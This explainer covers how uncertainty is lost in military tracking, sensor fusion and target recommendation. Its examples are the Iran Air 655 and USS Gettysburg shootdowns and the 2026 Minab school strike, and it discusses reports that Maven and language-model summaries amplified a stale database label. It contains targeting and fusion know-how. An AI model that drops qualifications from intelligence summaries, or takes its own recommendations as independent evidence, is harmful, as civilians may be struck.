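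While the lorry is behind a barn, the filter has no measurements to correct its predictions, so the variance grows by Q at every step. Ten steps of four seconds take it from 20 to 20 + 10 × 64 = 660, a standard deviation of about 26 metres. Even that may be too small, because the calculation assumes that the driver's changes of speed are independent from one step to the next. If the speed estimate was wrong by 2 metres a second throughout, that alone adds 80 metres of error, and if the driver stopped behind the barn, the prediction is 600 metres out. A display that keeps showing the last position with its old 4.5-metre uncertainty hides this growing uncertainty from the operator. Uncertainty also grows unseen in old database records, over months.

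Now suppose two similar lorries, A and B, went behind the barn. Forty seconds later, the tracker predicts A at 600 metres along the road and B at 630. The camera sees lorries at 610 and 625. To assign these reports, a tracker typically discards pairings that are too far apart and then chooses the combination with the smallest total squared gap:

- A at 610 and B at 625: 10² + 5² = 125
- A at 625 and B at 610: 25² + 20² = 1,025

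The first combination has a much smaller total, but how strongly that favours it depends on the expected spread of the gaps. Each gap has a variance of 660 + 25 = 685. With normally distributed errors, the first combination is e^((1,025 − 125) / (2 × 685)), or about 1.9, times as likely as the second, which gives it a 66% chance of being right. Without the barn, when the variance was 125, the same gaps would have given it a 97% chance.

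If an analyst earlier saw men load rockets into A, there is now a 34% chance that the "rockets" label is on the wrong lorry. Most trackers that commit to one combination do not carry that uncertainty forward. After three such barns, the chance that the label is on the right lorry is 52%, only slightly better than guessing.

The filter's alarm doesn't detect a swap, because each track keeps receiving accurate reports from a real lorry and the gaps between predicted and reported positions stay small. A multiple-hypothesis tracker does better because it keeps both possible matches of tracks to lorries until a later observation, such as a number plate, shows which is correct. Its display also has to show that the identity is unresolved.

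### The track numbers of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the ship's tapes that the aircraft had climbed steadily and that its transponder had sent a civilian code throughout. Yet the crew thought it was an F-14 fighter, and several reported or remembered that it was descending.

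The F-14 label came from a signal that an operator assigned to the wrong aircraft. A ship can send a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically, either in a military-only mode or in one that civilian aircraft also use. The operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. But the area his equipment was querying did not follow the selected symbol and stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. The operator received a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and he reported the airliner as an F-14. The label stayed even though the code never reappeared and the main combat system never attached it to the airliner's track. The Department of Defense investigators recommended looking for a way to make the query area follow the selected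 track.

A second mix-up may explain the reports of a descent. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. The Aegis software matched the two reports and kept 4131 without alerting anyone, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that draws on interviews with the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers. Another American ship then assigned 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. By Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing, and someone typed in the number and got data for the jet. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's history command, accepts this version and concludes that the report was accurate but described the wrong aircraft.

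The official timeline gives it some support. About two minutes before the launch, one of the ship's consoles selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was between 20 and 25 miles away and flying at about 360 knots. Crew members later remembered the target's speed as 445 or 450 knots, faster than the airliner ever flew before the missiles hit it.

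The Department of Defense investigators instead thought that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected, and that one man might have misread his display or confused range with altitude. They also ruled out a track crossover, but their finding concerns two aircraft sharing the number 4131 and does not explain the reuse of 4474. Rogers had an obvious interest in blaming the numbering. The crew's memories are also unreliable evidence for that explanation, because the altitude many of them gave, 7,800 feet, was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The speed they remembered could come from the same moment.

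The timeline shows that the ship's system used track number 4474 for two aircraft within a few minutes. Neither the timeline nor the tapes show whether the wrong aircraft's data reached Rogers, because the tapes did not record what he and his main air-defence adviser did at their own consoles. A system could prevent this kind of mix-up by alerting the crew whenever a track's number changes and not reusing the old number until nobody is likely to ask for it.

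## Why can combining sources make an error look certain?

Adding another source can reveal some errors that do not show up in a single sensor's data, provided the new source makes different mistakes. If it makes the same ones, combining the sources leaves the result wrong and raises the probability assigned to it.

### Two alerts on one vehicle

In the province with 10,000 vehicles and 100 launchers, a vehicle flagged by the drone's detector had a 15.4% chance of being a launcher, or odds of 18:99. Suppose a radar satellite with the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate scans the same vehicles and flags the same one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 18 again, which gives 324:99, or 76.6%. If an aircraft's infrared camera with the same rates also flags the vehicle, the odds become 5,832:99, or 98.3%.

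| Sensors that flag the vehicle | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Drone and satellite | 81 | about 25 | 76.6% |
| Drone, satellite and aircraft | about 73 | about 1 | 98.3% |

Each added sensor misses a tenth of the launchers but removes 19 out of 20 false alarms. If the satellite does not flag a vehicle that the drone flagged, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, and the chance that the vehicle is a launcher drops from 15.4% to 1.9%.

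Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sensors err independently. Among vehicles that are not launchers, the satellite must be no more likely to flag one that the drone wrongly flagged than one that the drone did not flag. Among launchers, the satellite must be no more likely to miss one that the drone missed than one that the drone detected. The sensors will still often agree because both respond to launchers, but that agreement does not make the multiplication invalid.

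Suppose the satellite is replaced by a second detector that runs on the drone's own video and makes exactly the same mistakes. All 585 flagged vehicles then get two alerts, and 90 of them are launchers, so the true share is still 15.4%. But a system that multiplies the odds by 18 for each alert will report a 76.6% chance that each one is a launcher. With a third identical detector, it will report 98.3%.

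Partial copying causes most of the same overconfidence. Suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms but finds launchers independently. Both detectors then flag 81 launchers and about 248 other vehicles, so only about 25% of the vehicles flagged twice are launchers. The second alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, a tenth of the value the system uses.

| False alarms that the second detector repeats | True share of launchers among double alerts |
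| --- | --- |
| 5% (independent) | 76.6% |
| 10% | 62.1% |
| 25% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 24.7% |

The system reports 76.6% in every row. To expose the problem, engineers have to run both detectors on the same vehicles, with known identities, and count how often both are wrong about the same one. Testing each detector separately would miss it, because the second detector has a 5% false-alarm rate throughout. Among 9,900 ordinary vehicles, independent detectors would produce about 25 double false alarms. A count of 248 would show that the second alert adds very little evidence.

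### Where false agreement comes from

When sensors make the same mistake, the cause is often the object itself. A crane lorry with its boom folded has much the same outline in daylight and in infrared, so two cameras can both misidentify it even if they share no equipment. A sensor that measures something else, such as radio emissions, is more likely to reveal the mistake than a third camera.

A shared training set has a similar effect. Two companies may write entirely different detectors, but if they train them on the same pictures, both detectors may mistake a well-drilling rig for a launcher.

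A shared database can copy one error into several reports before the fusion software combines them. Suppose an old entry lists a building as an arms depot. An analyst who has read the entry labels the vans outside as military supply vehicles, and a separate program uses the same entry to classify the building. The fusion software then receives an imagery report and a records report that look like two separate sources but both depend on that entry.

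A network can also send a report back to its source, where it is counted as new evidence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, lists decentralised networks, the fusion of tracks from separate filters and the reuse of old maps as settings where estimates may be correlated to an unknown degree. Suppose a drone estimates a lorry's position with a standard deviation of 5 metres and sends the estimate to headquarters, which puts it on the shared map. The drone's software then receives the map position and fuses it with its own estimate as if the two were independent, as the correction step of a basic Kalman filter assumes. The variance halves from 25 to 12.5 square metres. After ten such round trips the stated standard deviation is 16 centimetres, although the drone has taken only one reading. In the same way, the probability that a launcher alert is correct would rise from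 15.4% to 98.3% if the alert returned twice.

Permanent serial numbers on reports let a receiver discard repeats. This stops working when a headquarters combines several reports into a new estimate and passes on only that estimate, because the receiver can't tell whether it includes the receiver's own report.

### Fusing with unknown dependence

Covariance intersection is a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how far their errors overlap. Its formulas are:

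P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x and P are the fused estimate and its variance. For a state with several components, the P's are covariance matrices, which also record how the components' errors vary together. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and software usually picks the value that minimizes the fused uncertainty. Fusion that assumes independence uses the same formulas with both weights set to 1, so it adds the information from the two estimates in full. Covariance intersection makes the weights sum to 1, so it does not count shared information twice.

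Covariance intersection is more cautious than fusion that assumes independence, but less precise. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Fusing them as if they were independent gives a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If the estimates are in fact independent, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation 41% larger than necessary. For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, its result can never be more precise than the better input.

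Covariance intersection improves precision more when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor locates the lorry to within 5 metres along the road and 20 metres across it, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights locates the lorry to within about 6.9 metres in both directions. Fusion that assumes the sensors' errors are independent would give 4.9 metres.

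*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the method guarantees a large enough fused uncertainty only if neither input understates its own. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of the bent camera mount. If two trackers each report an uncertainty of half a metre when their error is 30 metres, the fused estimate will also have an uncertainty of half a metre.

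Engineers who know something about how the errors depend on each other can recover part of the lost precision. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) treats a variant of covariance intersection that divides each error into a part that may be shared and a part known to be independent. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 1, split equally between the two parts. Averaging them leaves the shared part at 0.5 in the worst case and cuts the independent part to 0.25, for a total of 0.75. This is midway between the naive answer of 0.5 and the cautious answer of 1. Covariance intersection can also be more pessimistic than necessary. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) compares it with a method designed around the worst possible correlation and, in one example, calls the covariance intersection bound "very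 conservative".

These formulas apply to measurements such as position. For labels, a comparable precaution is to average the sources' log-odds instead of adding up their evidence, so two alerts that each imply a 15.4% chance of a launcher still give 15.4% together. This rule of thumb lacks the formulas' guarantee and can still overstate the probability. If the second detector repeated every false alarm from the first but detected real launchers independently, the correct figure would be 14.1%.

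For planned strikes, it is usually better to accept the loss of precision, because an unnecessarily wide estimate leads at most to another look at the target. Air-defence crews may not have time for another look, so measuring the dependence between sources in advance is more useful for them.

### When no reply arrives

Fusion software and crews also draw conclusions from missing signals. The most important case is identification friend or foe (IFF), the type of transponder query that misled the crew of the Vincennes. The current American military version, Mode 5, is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend. How much weight a missing reply deserves depends on whether the equipment works.

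As an invented example, suppose a friendly aircraft answers 99% of queries when the equipment works, a missile never answers, and the contact has a 20% chance of being a missile before the query.

| State of the IFF equipment | Chance that a friend seems silent | Likelihood ratio for "missile" | Chance of a missile after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly working | 1% | 100 | 96% |
| 20% chance of a fault | 20.8% | 4.8 | 55% |
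| Certainly broken | 100% | 1 | 20% |

In all three cases, the operator sees a contact that does not reply. An operator who believes the equipment is working will be 96% sure the contact is a missile, but if the equipment is broken, the query has added no evidence. Even when the equipment works perfectly, the lack of a reply does not distinguish an enemy from a civilian, because airliners do not carry military codes.

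Treating an uninformative report as confirmation contributed to an American airstrike that killed American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2014. The troops wore infrared strobe lights so that aircraft could recognise them. According to The Washington Times (2014), the B-1B bomber overhead flew an orbit so wide that its crew's night-vision goggles could not pick up the strobes. The pilot, apparently unaware of this, told the ground controller that he saw none, and his report was treated as confirmation of the target. From that distance he would have seen no strobes whether the people below were American or enemy, so his report had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence for either.

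In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) says that the battery had classified the jet as a missile homing in on its radar, and that American investigators thought the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. A British inquiry found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace. Without an IFF reply, the battery's crew had few other ways to discover that the target was a friendly aircraft.

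*The Wrong Target* (Rasmussen, 2007), a thesis by a US Navy commander, describes combat identification as the result of fusing data from many sources and notes that no universal system for it existed. Several sources should protect a crew against the failure of one, provided they don't fail together and the crew knows when one has stopped working.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the 21st the group first struck the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships. The Houthis hit back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. According to an American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack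 drones, so an unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier that night could well have been another missile.

The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for days. Its logbook shows an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown, when there should have been none. Shukla adds that nobody told the chain of command about five more failures and resets in the last five hours. According to the Navy's investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, old IFF data stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system failed to match IFF data with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar data from ships and aircraft. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft broadcast their position and identity, was also down from about 6 p.m. to just after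 9 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Marine Corps Times.

The Gettysburg's crew was poorly prepared to compensate. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that the crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

Shortly after 11 p.m., two Super Hornet jets were returning to the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre was changing over at the time, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, the IFF was malfunctioning, and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025).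 Observers on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Shukla's chronology, the ship detected them at 11:23 and fired the first SM-2 missile at 11:24. The leading jet was at 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They were part of the same strike group as the cruiser and were guiding the jet in to land when the cruiser fired.

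The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The cruiser fired at the jet behind them 92 seconds after the first launch, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), though Shukla puts the gap at about 40 seconds. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind him. The cruiser nearly fired on a third jet, but somebody on board yelled "abort".

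At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the group and could overrule the cruiser, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times's report on the investigation. A prompt order might have prevented the second launch. The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped that launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

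### Crew or equipment?

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, mentions only human causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and too little "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when they see a mistake) on the cruiser. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems to conflict with the malfunctions it lists. But the investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists the deficient state of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the shootdown.

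Still, the investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) says they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The evidence supports this conclusion, because the carrier's controllers knew where the leading jet was, and a cruiser crew that knew its IFF was faulty would have had an obvious reason to ask them.

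But the equipment fault had disabled the safeguard meant to catch this kind of human error. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically queries a target before launching a missile and cannot fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If the reply does not get through, the safeguard does not block the launch. Eyer adds that ships under attack have to engage anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a broken receiver can make a friendly jet a permitted target.

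Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report, relying partly on insiders, and the public version is too heavily redacted to confirm all the details. By his account, an operator had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landing reduced the radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew identified it as a missile. He also says that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports, which can identify an aircraft by its radar emissions, were all getting stuck in a single computer subsystem.

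If he is right, the crew's three identification channels shared a point of failure. Suppose each channel fails to identify a friendly jet one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all three would miss the same jet only once in a thousand times, so the lack of a friendly identification from all three would be very strong evidence of an enemy. If a fault in the shared subsystem causes all the failures, all three channels fail together one time in ten, and the lack of an identification from all three is no stronger evidence than the lack of one from a single channel.

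"Unknown" on the cruiser's screens could mean that a contact had failed to answer or that the ship could not process its answer. A display that distinguished the two and warned that the IFF was faulty would have given the new watch the information it most needed, though it would not have ensured that anyone called the carrier. The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working, and training and proper handovers can correct such a belief as well as software can.

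Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, so replacing the Gettysburg's captain could not have solved it. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system and had started 15 training initiatives. In test exercises in March 2025, three months after the shootdown, another cruiser and a destroyer tracked aircraft together over the Cooperative Engagement Capability network. The exercises revealed performance issues in both Aegis and the network, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The Navy expects to finish testing that generation of Aegis software in fiscal year 2027.

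## How does a doubtful record become a recommended target?

After fusion, each object or building has a record with a label, a location and perhaps a probability. Recommendation software usually uses a threshold to pick some of these records, a score to rank them and a summary to describe them to an analyst. Each step can remove doubt from a record even though nobody has gathered new evidence.

### Thresholds

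The software recommends an object as a target when its estimated probability of being military reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the probabilities are calibrated, and 100 objects reach it.

| Probability of being military | Objects | Expected right | Expected wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 50 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 31 |

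If the list shows only the word "military" beside each object, all 100 look alike. Suppose the staff have time to recheck 50 of them. If they could see the probabilities, they would recheck the 50 objects at 0.55 and could expect to examine 22.5 of the 31 wrong ones. Without the probabilities, they would have to choose at random and would examine about 15.5.

The loss is worse when a recommendation depends on several thresholds. Suppose a strike on a building is justified only if the compound belongs to the enemy's navy, the building belongs to the compound, and neither fact has changed since the last check. Each condition has an independent 80% chance of being true, and each stage passes anything above 70%. The record passes all three stages, but the chance that all three conditions hold is 0.8³, or 51%, which is below the 70% threshold. Engineers can avoid this by passing the probabilities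 along and applying a threshold only at the end.

### Old labels

A label in a target database often records a judgment somebody made years ago. Unless its designers add a way to do so, the database doesn't increase the uncertainty of a label such as "naval facility" as time passes, as a Kalman filter does when it receives no new measurements. If a share c of such buildings changes use each year, the chance that an initially correct label has stayed correct for t years is (1 − c)ᵗ.

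| Buildings that change use each year | Still right after 1 year | After 7 years | After 13 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| 2% | 98% | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 69.8% | 51.3% |

These rates are invented, and real rates would differ between a missile silo and an office block. But even at 0.5% a year, a list of 1,000 entries that nobody has checked for seven years would contain about 35 buildings that have changed use.

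Software could apply this formula automatically, so that an old label would eventually drop below the threshold and someone would have to look at the building again. The database would need to record when someone last confirmed the building's use. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, since an analyst may have corrected only a coordinate or the spelling of a name.

In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

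### Ranking

Commanders can't strike every nominated target at once, so somebody has to rank them. Every score used in the ranking has some error. Overestimated sites move up the list and underestimated sites move down, so overestimates are more common at the top than in the list as a whole. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and auction economists call it the winner's curse.

If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other, the expected true value of a site with score x is

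μ + [σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²)] × (x − μ)

Here μ is the average score, σₛ² is the variance of the true values (the signal) and σₙ² is the variance of the errors (the noise). If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a site's true value is on average only half as far above the mean as its score. Among 1,000 sites with an average value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for both signal and noise, the ten highest scores will average about 88, but the true values of those sites will average about 69.

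In that example, the order is still the best available because every score shrinks by the same fraction. This changes when some records are better than others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 for the half of the sites that are well documented and 20 for the half that are poorly documented. The fraction is then 0.8 for the well-documented sites and 0.2 for the poorly documented ones.

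| Site | Score | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well documented | 70 | 66 |
| Poorly documented | 90 | 58 |

Ranking by raw score puts the second site far above the first, although the first is probably the better target. About 22 of the 500 poorly documented sites would score above 88, but usually none of the 500 well-documented sites would, so the top of the list would consist almost entirely of poorly documented sites.

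Engineers can correct for this by shrinking each score before ranking, but they need an estimate of how noisy each record is, and a system that has reduced the record to a label no longer has that estimate.

Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the Iran campaign, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) reports that a defence official described a possible further use of AI in March 2026. Staff would give a list of targets to a generative model on a classified system and ask which to strike first, and humans would vet the answer. The Pentagon has not published how Maven scores targets, so outsiders can't check whether the scoring accounts for uneven records.

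### Summaries

Few analysts have time to read every document behind a list of targets. Maven uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise relevant documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). One interviewee told Good Morning America that such a model "can almost write the first draft of the intelligence report" for an analyst to review.

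Suppose a file contains this passage: "Imagery from 2019 shows vans of a type sold to both the army and civilian firms. One source says the site has since closed." A summary might read "Army supply depot with army vans on site". This is shorter and easier to use, but it omits the date, the civilian explanation for the vans and the possible closure. People drop qualifications like these too, especially when they have only one line on a slide. If a record is rewritten five times, and each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a given qualification, that qualification has only a 59% chance of reaching the last reader.

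Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey research on how such losses happen in systems built around language models. They define an uncertainty signal as any recorded quantity that the next user treats as evidence of uncertainty, which could be a probability, a score from a checking program or a written warning. They describe each use of a signal with a formula:

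u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

Here s is the signal, o is what it is about, d is its role in the decision, r is where it is available, a is whose uncertainty it expresses, and c is who acts on it. An engineer can write out these six parts on both sides of an interface between two programs and see which have changed.

Xia and colleagues use an office assistant as their running example. An employee asks whether a contractor may have an exception to the rules on buying laptops, and the software retrieves rules that cover employees but include little about contractors. A well-designed system records this gap, tries another search, and then shows the employee a warning that the rules it found look incomplete and that a person should review the case. If the search component doesn't pass on its record of the gap, the model may still write a fluent answer, and the employee will see no warning. Xia and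 colleagues conclude that later human governance cannot restore a signal lost between two software components. In targeting, an officer reviewing a recommendation without that signal could still order a new photograph, but would see no particular reason on the screen to do so.

People can also misread what a confidence score measures. A model might assign 95% confidence to its summary matching the files. If the screen shows "95%" next to the name of a building, a hurried reader may take it as the chance that the building is a lawful target. The summary could match the files perfectly even if the files are ten years old and the building is now a school.

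The survey also separates signals that inform people from signals that control what the system does next. A warning that a record is out of date might appear in a corner of the screen, or it might block the record until somebody checks it. Xia and colleagues study language-model systems in general and do not measure how often military software loses a signal, but their questions apply equally well to databases and the people who use them.

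### A naval base that became a school

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door.

A satellite image from 2013 shows the future school and the base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2016 shows a fence between them and a separate entrance. In later images, The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

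The school was easy to find in public sources. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* mentions its "years-long online presence", and Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as military in the target database when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

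At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official says that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the finding did not spread widely enough among military and intelligence staff. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Those reviews may have made the entry look better supported than it was, if later users took a recent review as confirmation.

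The imagery used for the target was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence first appeared in satellite images, and could have shown both the fence and the separate entrance. The age of the picture therefore can't fully explain the mistake. The military label was older than the picture, and apparently nobody used the picture to check it. Someone who expects to see a naval building may assume the fence was added for security.

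The war's priorities may have made the weak record more dangerous. President Trump made Iran's navy a top target, but the DIA had historically paid it less attention than Iran's missiles, according to The New York Times. A ranking that favors naval sites would move records that had received less attention up the list. There is no public evidence of what score, if any, the school's entry received.

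### The warnings about old data

CNN's sources said the target-development software had built-in alerts for users to re-verify outdated intelligence, The New Arab recounts. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Analysts could not update all the records before the attack began.

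If these accounts are right, the software detected that the data was old and warned its users, but the commanders who approved the strikes could go ahead without clearing the warning. In Xia and colleagues' terms, the warning communicated uncertainty but did not control what happened next. It is also weaker than the 2019 note, because it applies to every old record and does not identify the one whose site has become a school. If thousands of entries carry the same alert, users have little reason to worry about any one of them. The number of entries with alerts is not public.

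Other checks might have caught the error. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would normally have looked over a fixed target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. The comparison could have revealed the fence at once, but reviewers would have requested it only if they already had doubts, and the label and old imagery gave them little reason to. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison or carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

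The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the center's work on updating it. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon report found the center had lost most of its employees, had abandoned a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up its work. A current no-strike list could have alerted target developers to the building's new use. They did not know it was a school, according to the official who spoke to the Associated Press.

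### The strike and the number of dead

It was a school day, and staff telephoned parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs had been falling on Tehran since about 9:40 a.m. State media announced the closure of schools nationwide at 10:15. The Associated Press reports that one father collected his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after they had left. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press's analysis. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the school and that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself.

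Experts on a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That fits an error in the target data, where a precise weapon is given accurate coordinates for a building that the database describes wrongly, rather than a missile that went astray.

Counts of the dead vary:

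- Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 175 in March, according to The New York Times.
- Iranian authorities also gave a figure of 168, which appears in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).
- Minab's prosecutor counted 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
- The UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
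- Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press.

Cohen cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. But 168 is probably the total number of victims rather than the number of children, since the other detailed counts list between 110 and 123 children. The Airwars range has the best support because researchers spent months identifying the victims.

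### What part did AI play?

The early official accounts blamed people and old data. In March, investigators examined whether AI models or other data software had caused the error. Officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and described the error as a common human mistake in war. Albergotti reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The base would have been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more imagery and public information than people can.

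In September 2026 Bloomberg published a different account. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, but its headline goes further than the findings by naming only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

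These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The March statements concern the origin of the mistake, and there is strong evidence that people and databases produced it. The wrong label dates from the site's years as a base, before Project Maven existed. Bloomberg's report concerns how the label was used later. A system that reads "military" in the official database and recommends the site introduces no new error, but its users may take the recommendation as a sign that the entry has been checked. Just Security raised this possibility in March, writing that AI "may have laundered" the old classification and given it a false air of confidence. A recommendation based on the database entry adds no independent evidence that the site is military, just as a second detector adds none if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

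Albergotti's argument holds for a tool that someone directs at current imagery and public records, but not for one that summarises or ranks what is already in the database. If Maven used only the official target database, it had no access to the 2019 note. It is not publicly known whether Maven's screens showed the age of the entry, or whether staff would have examined the site more closely without the software.

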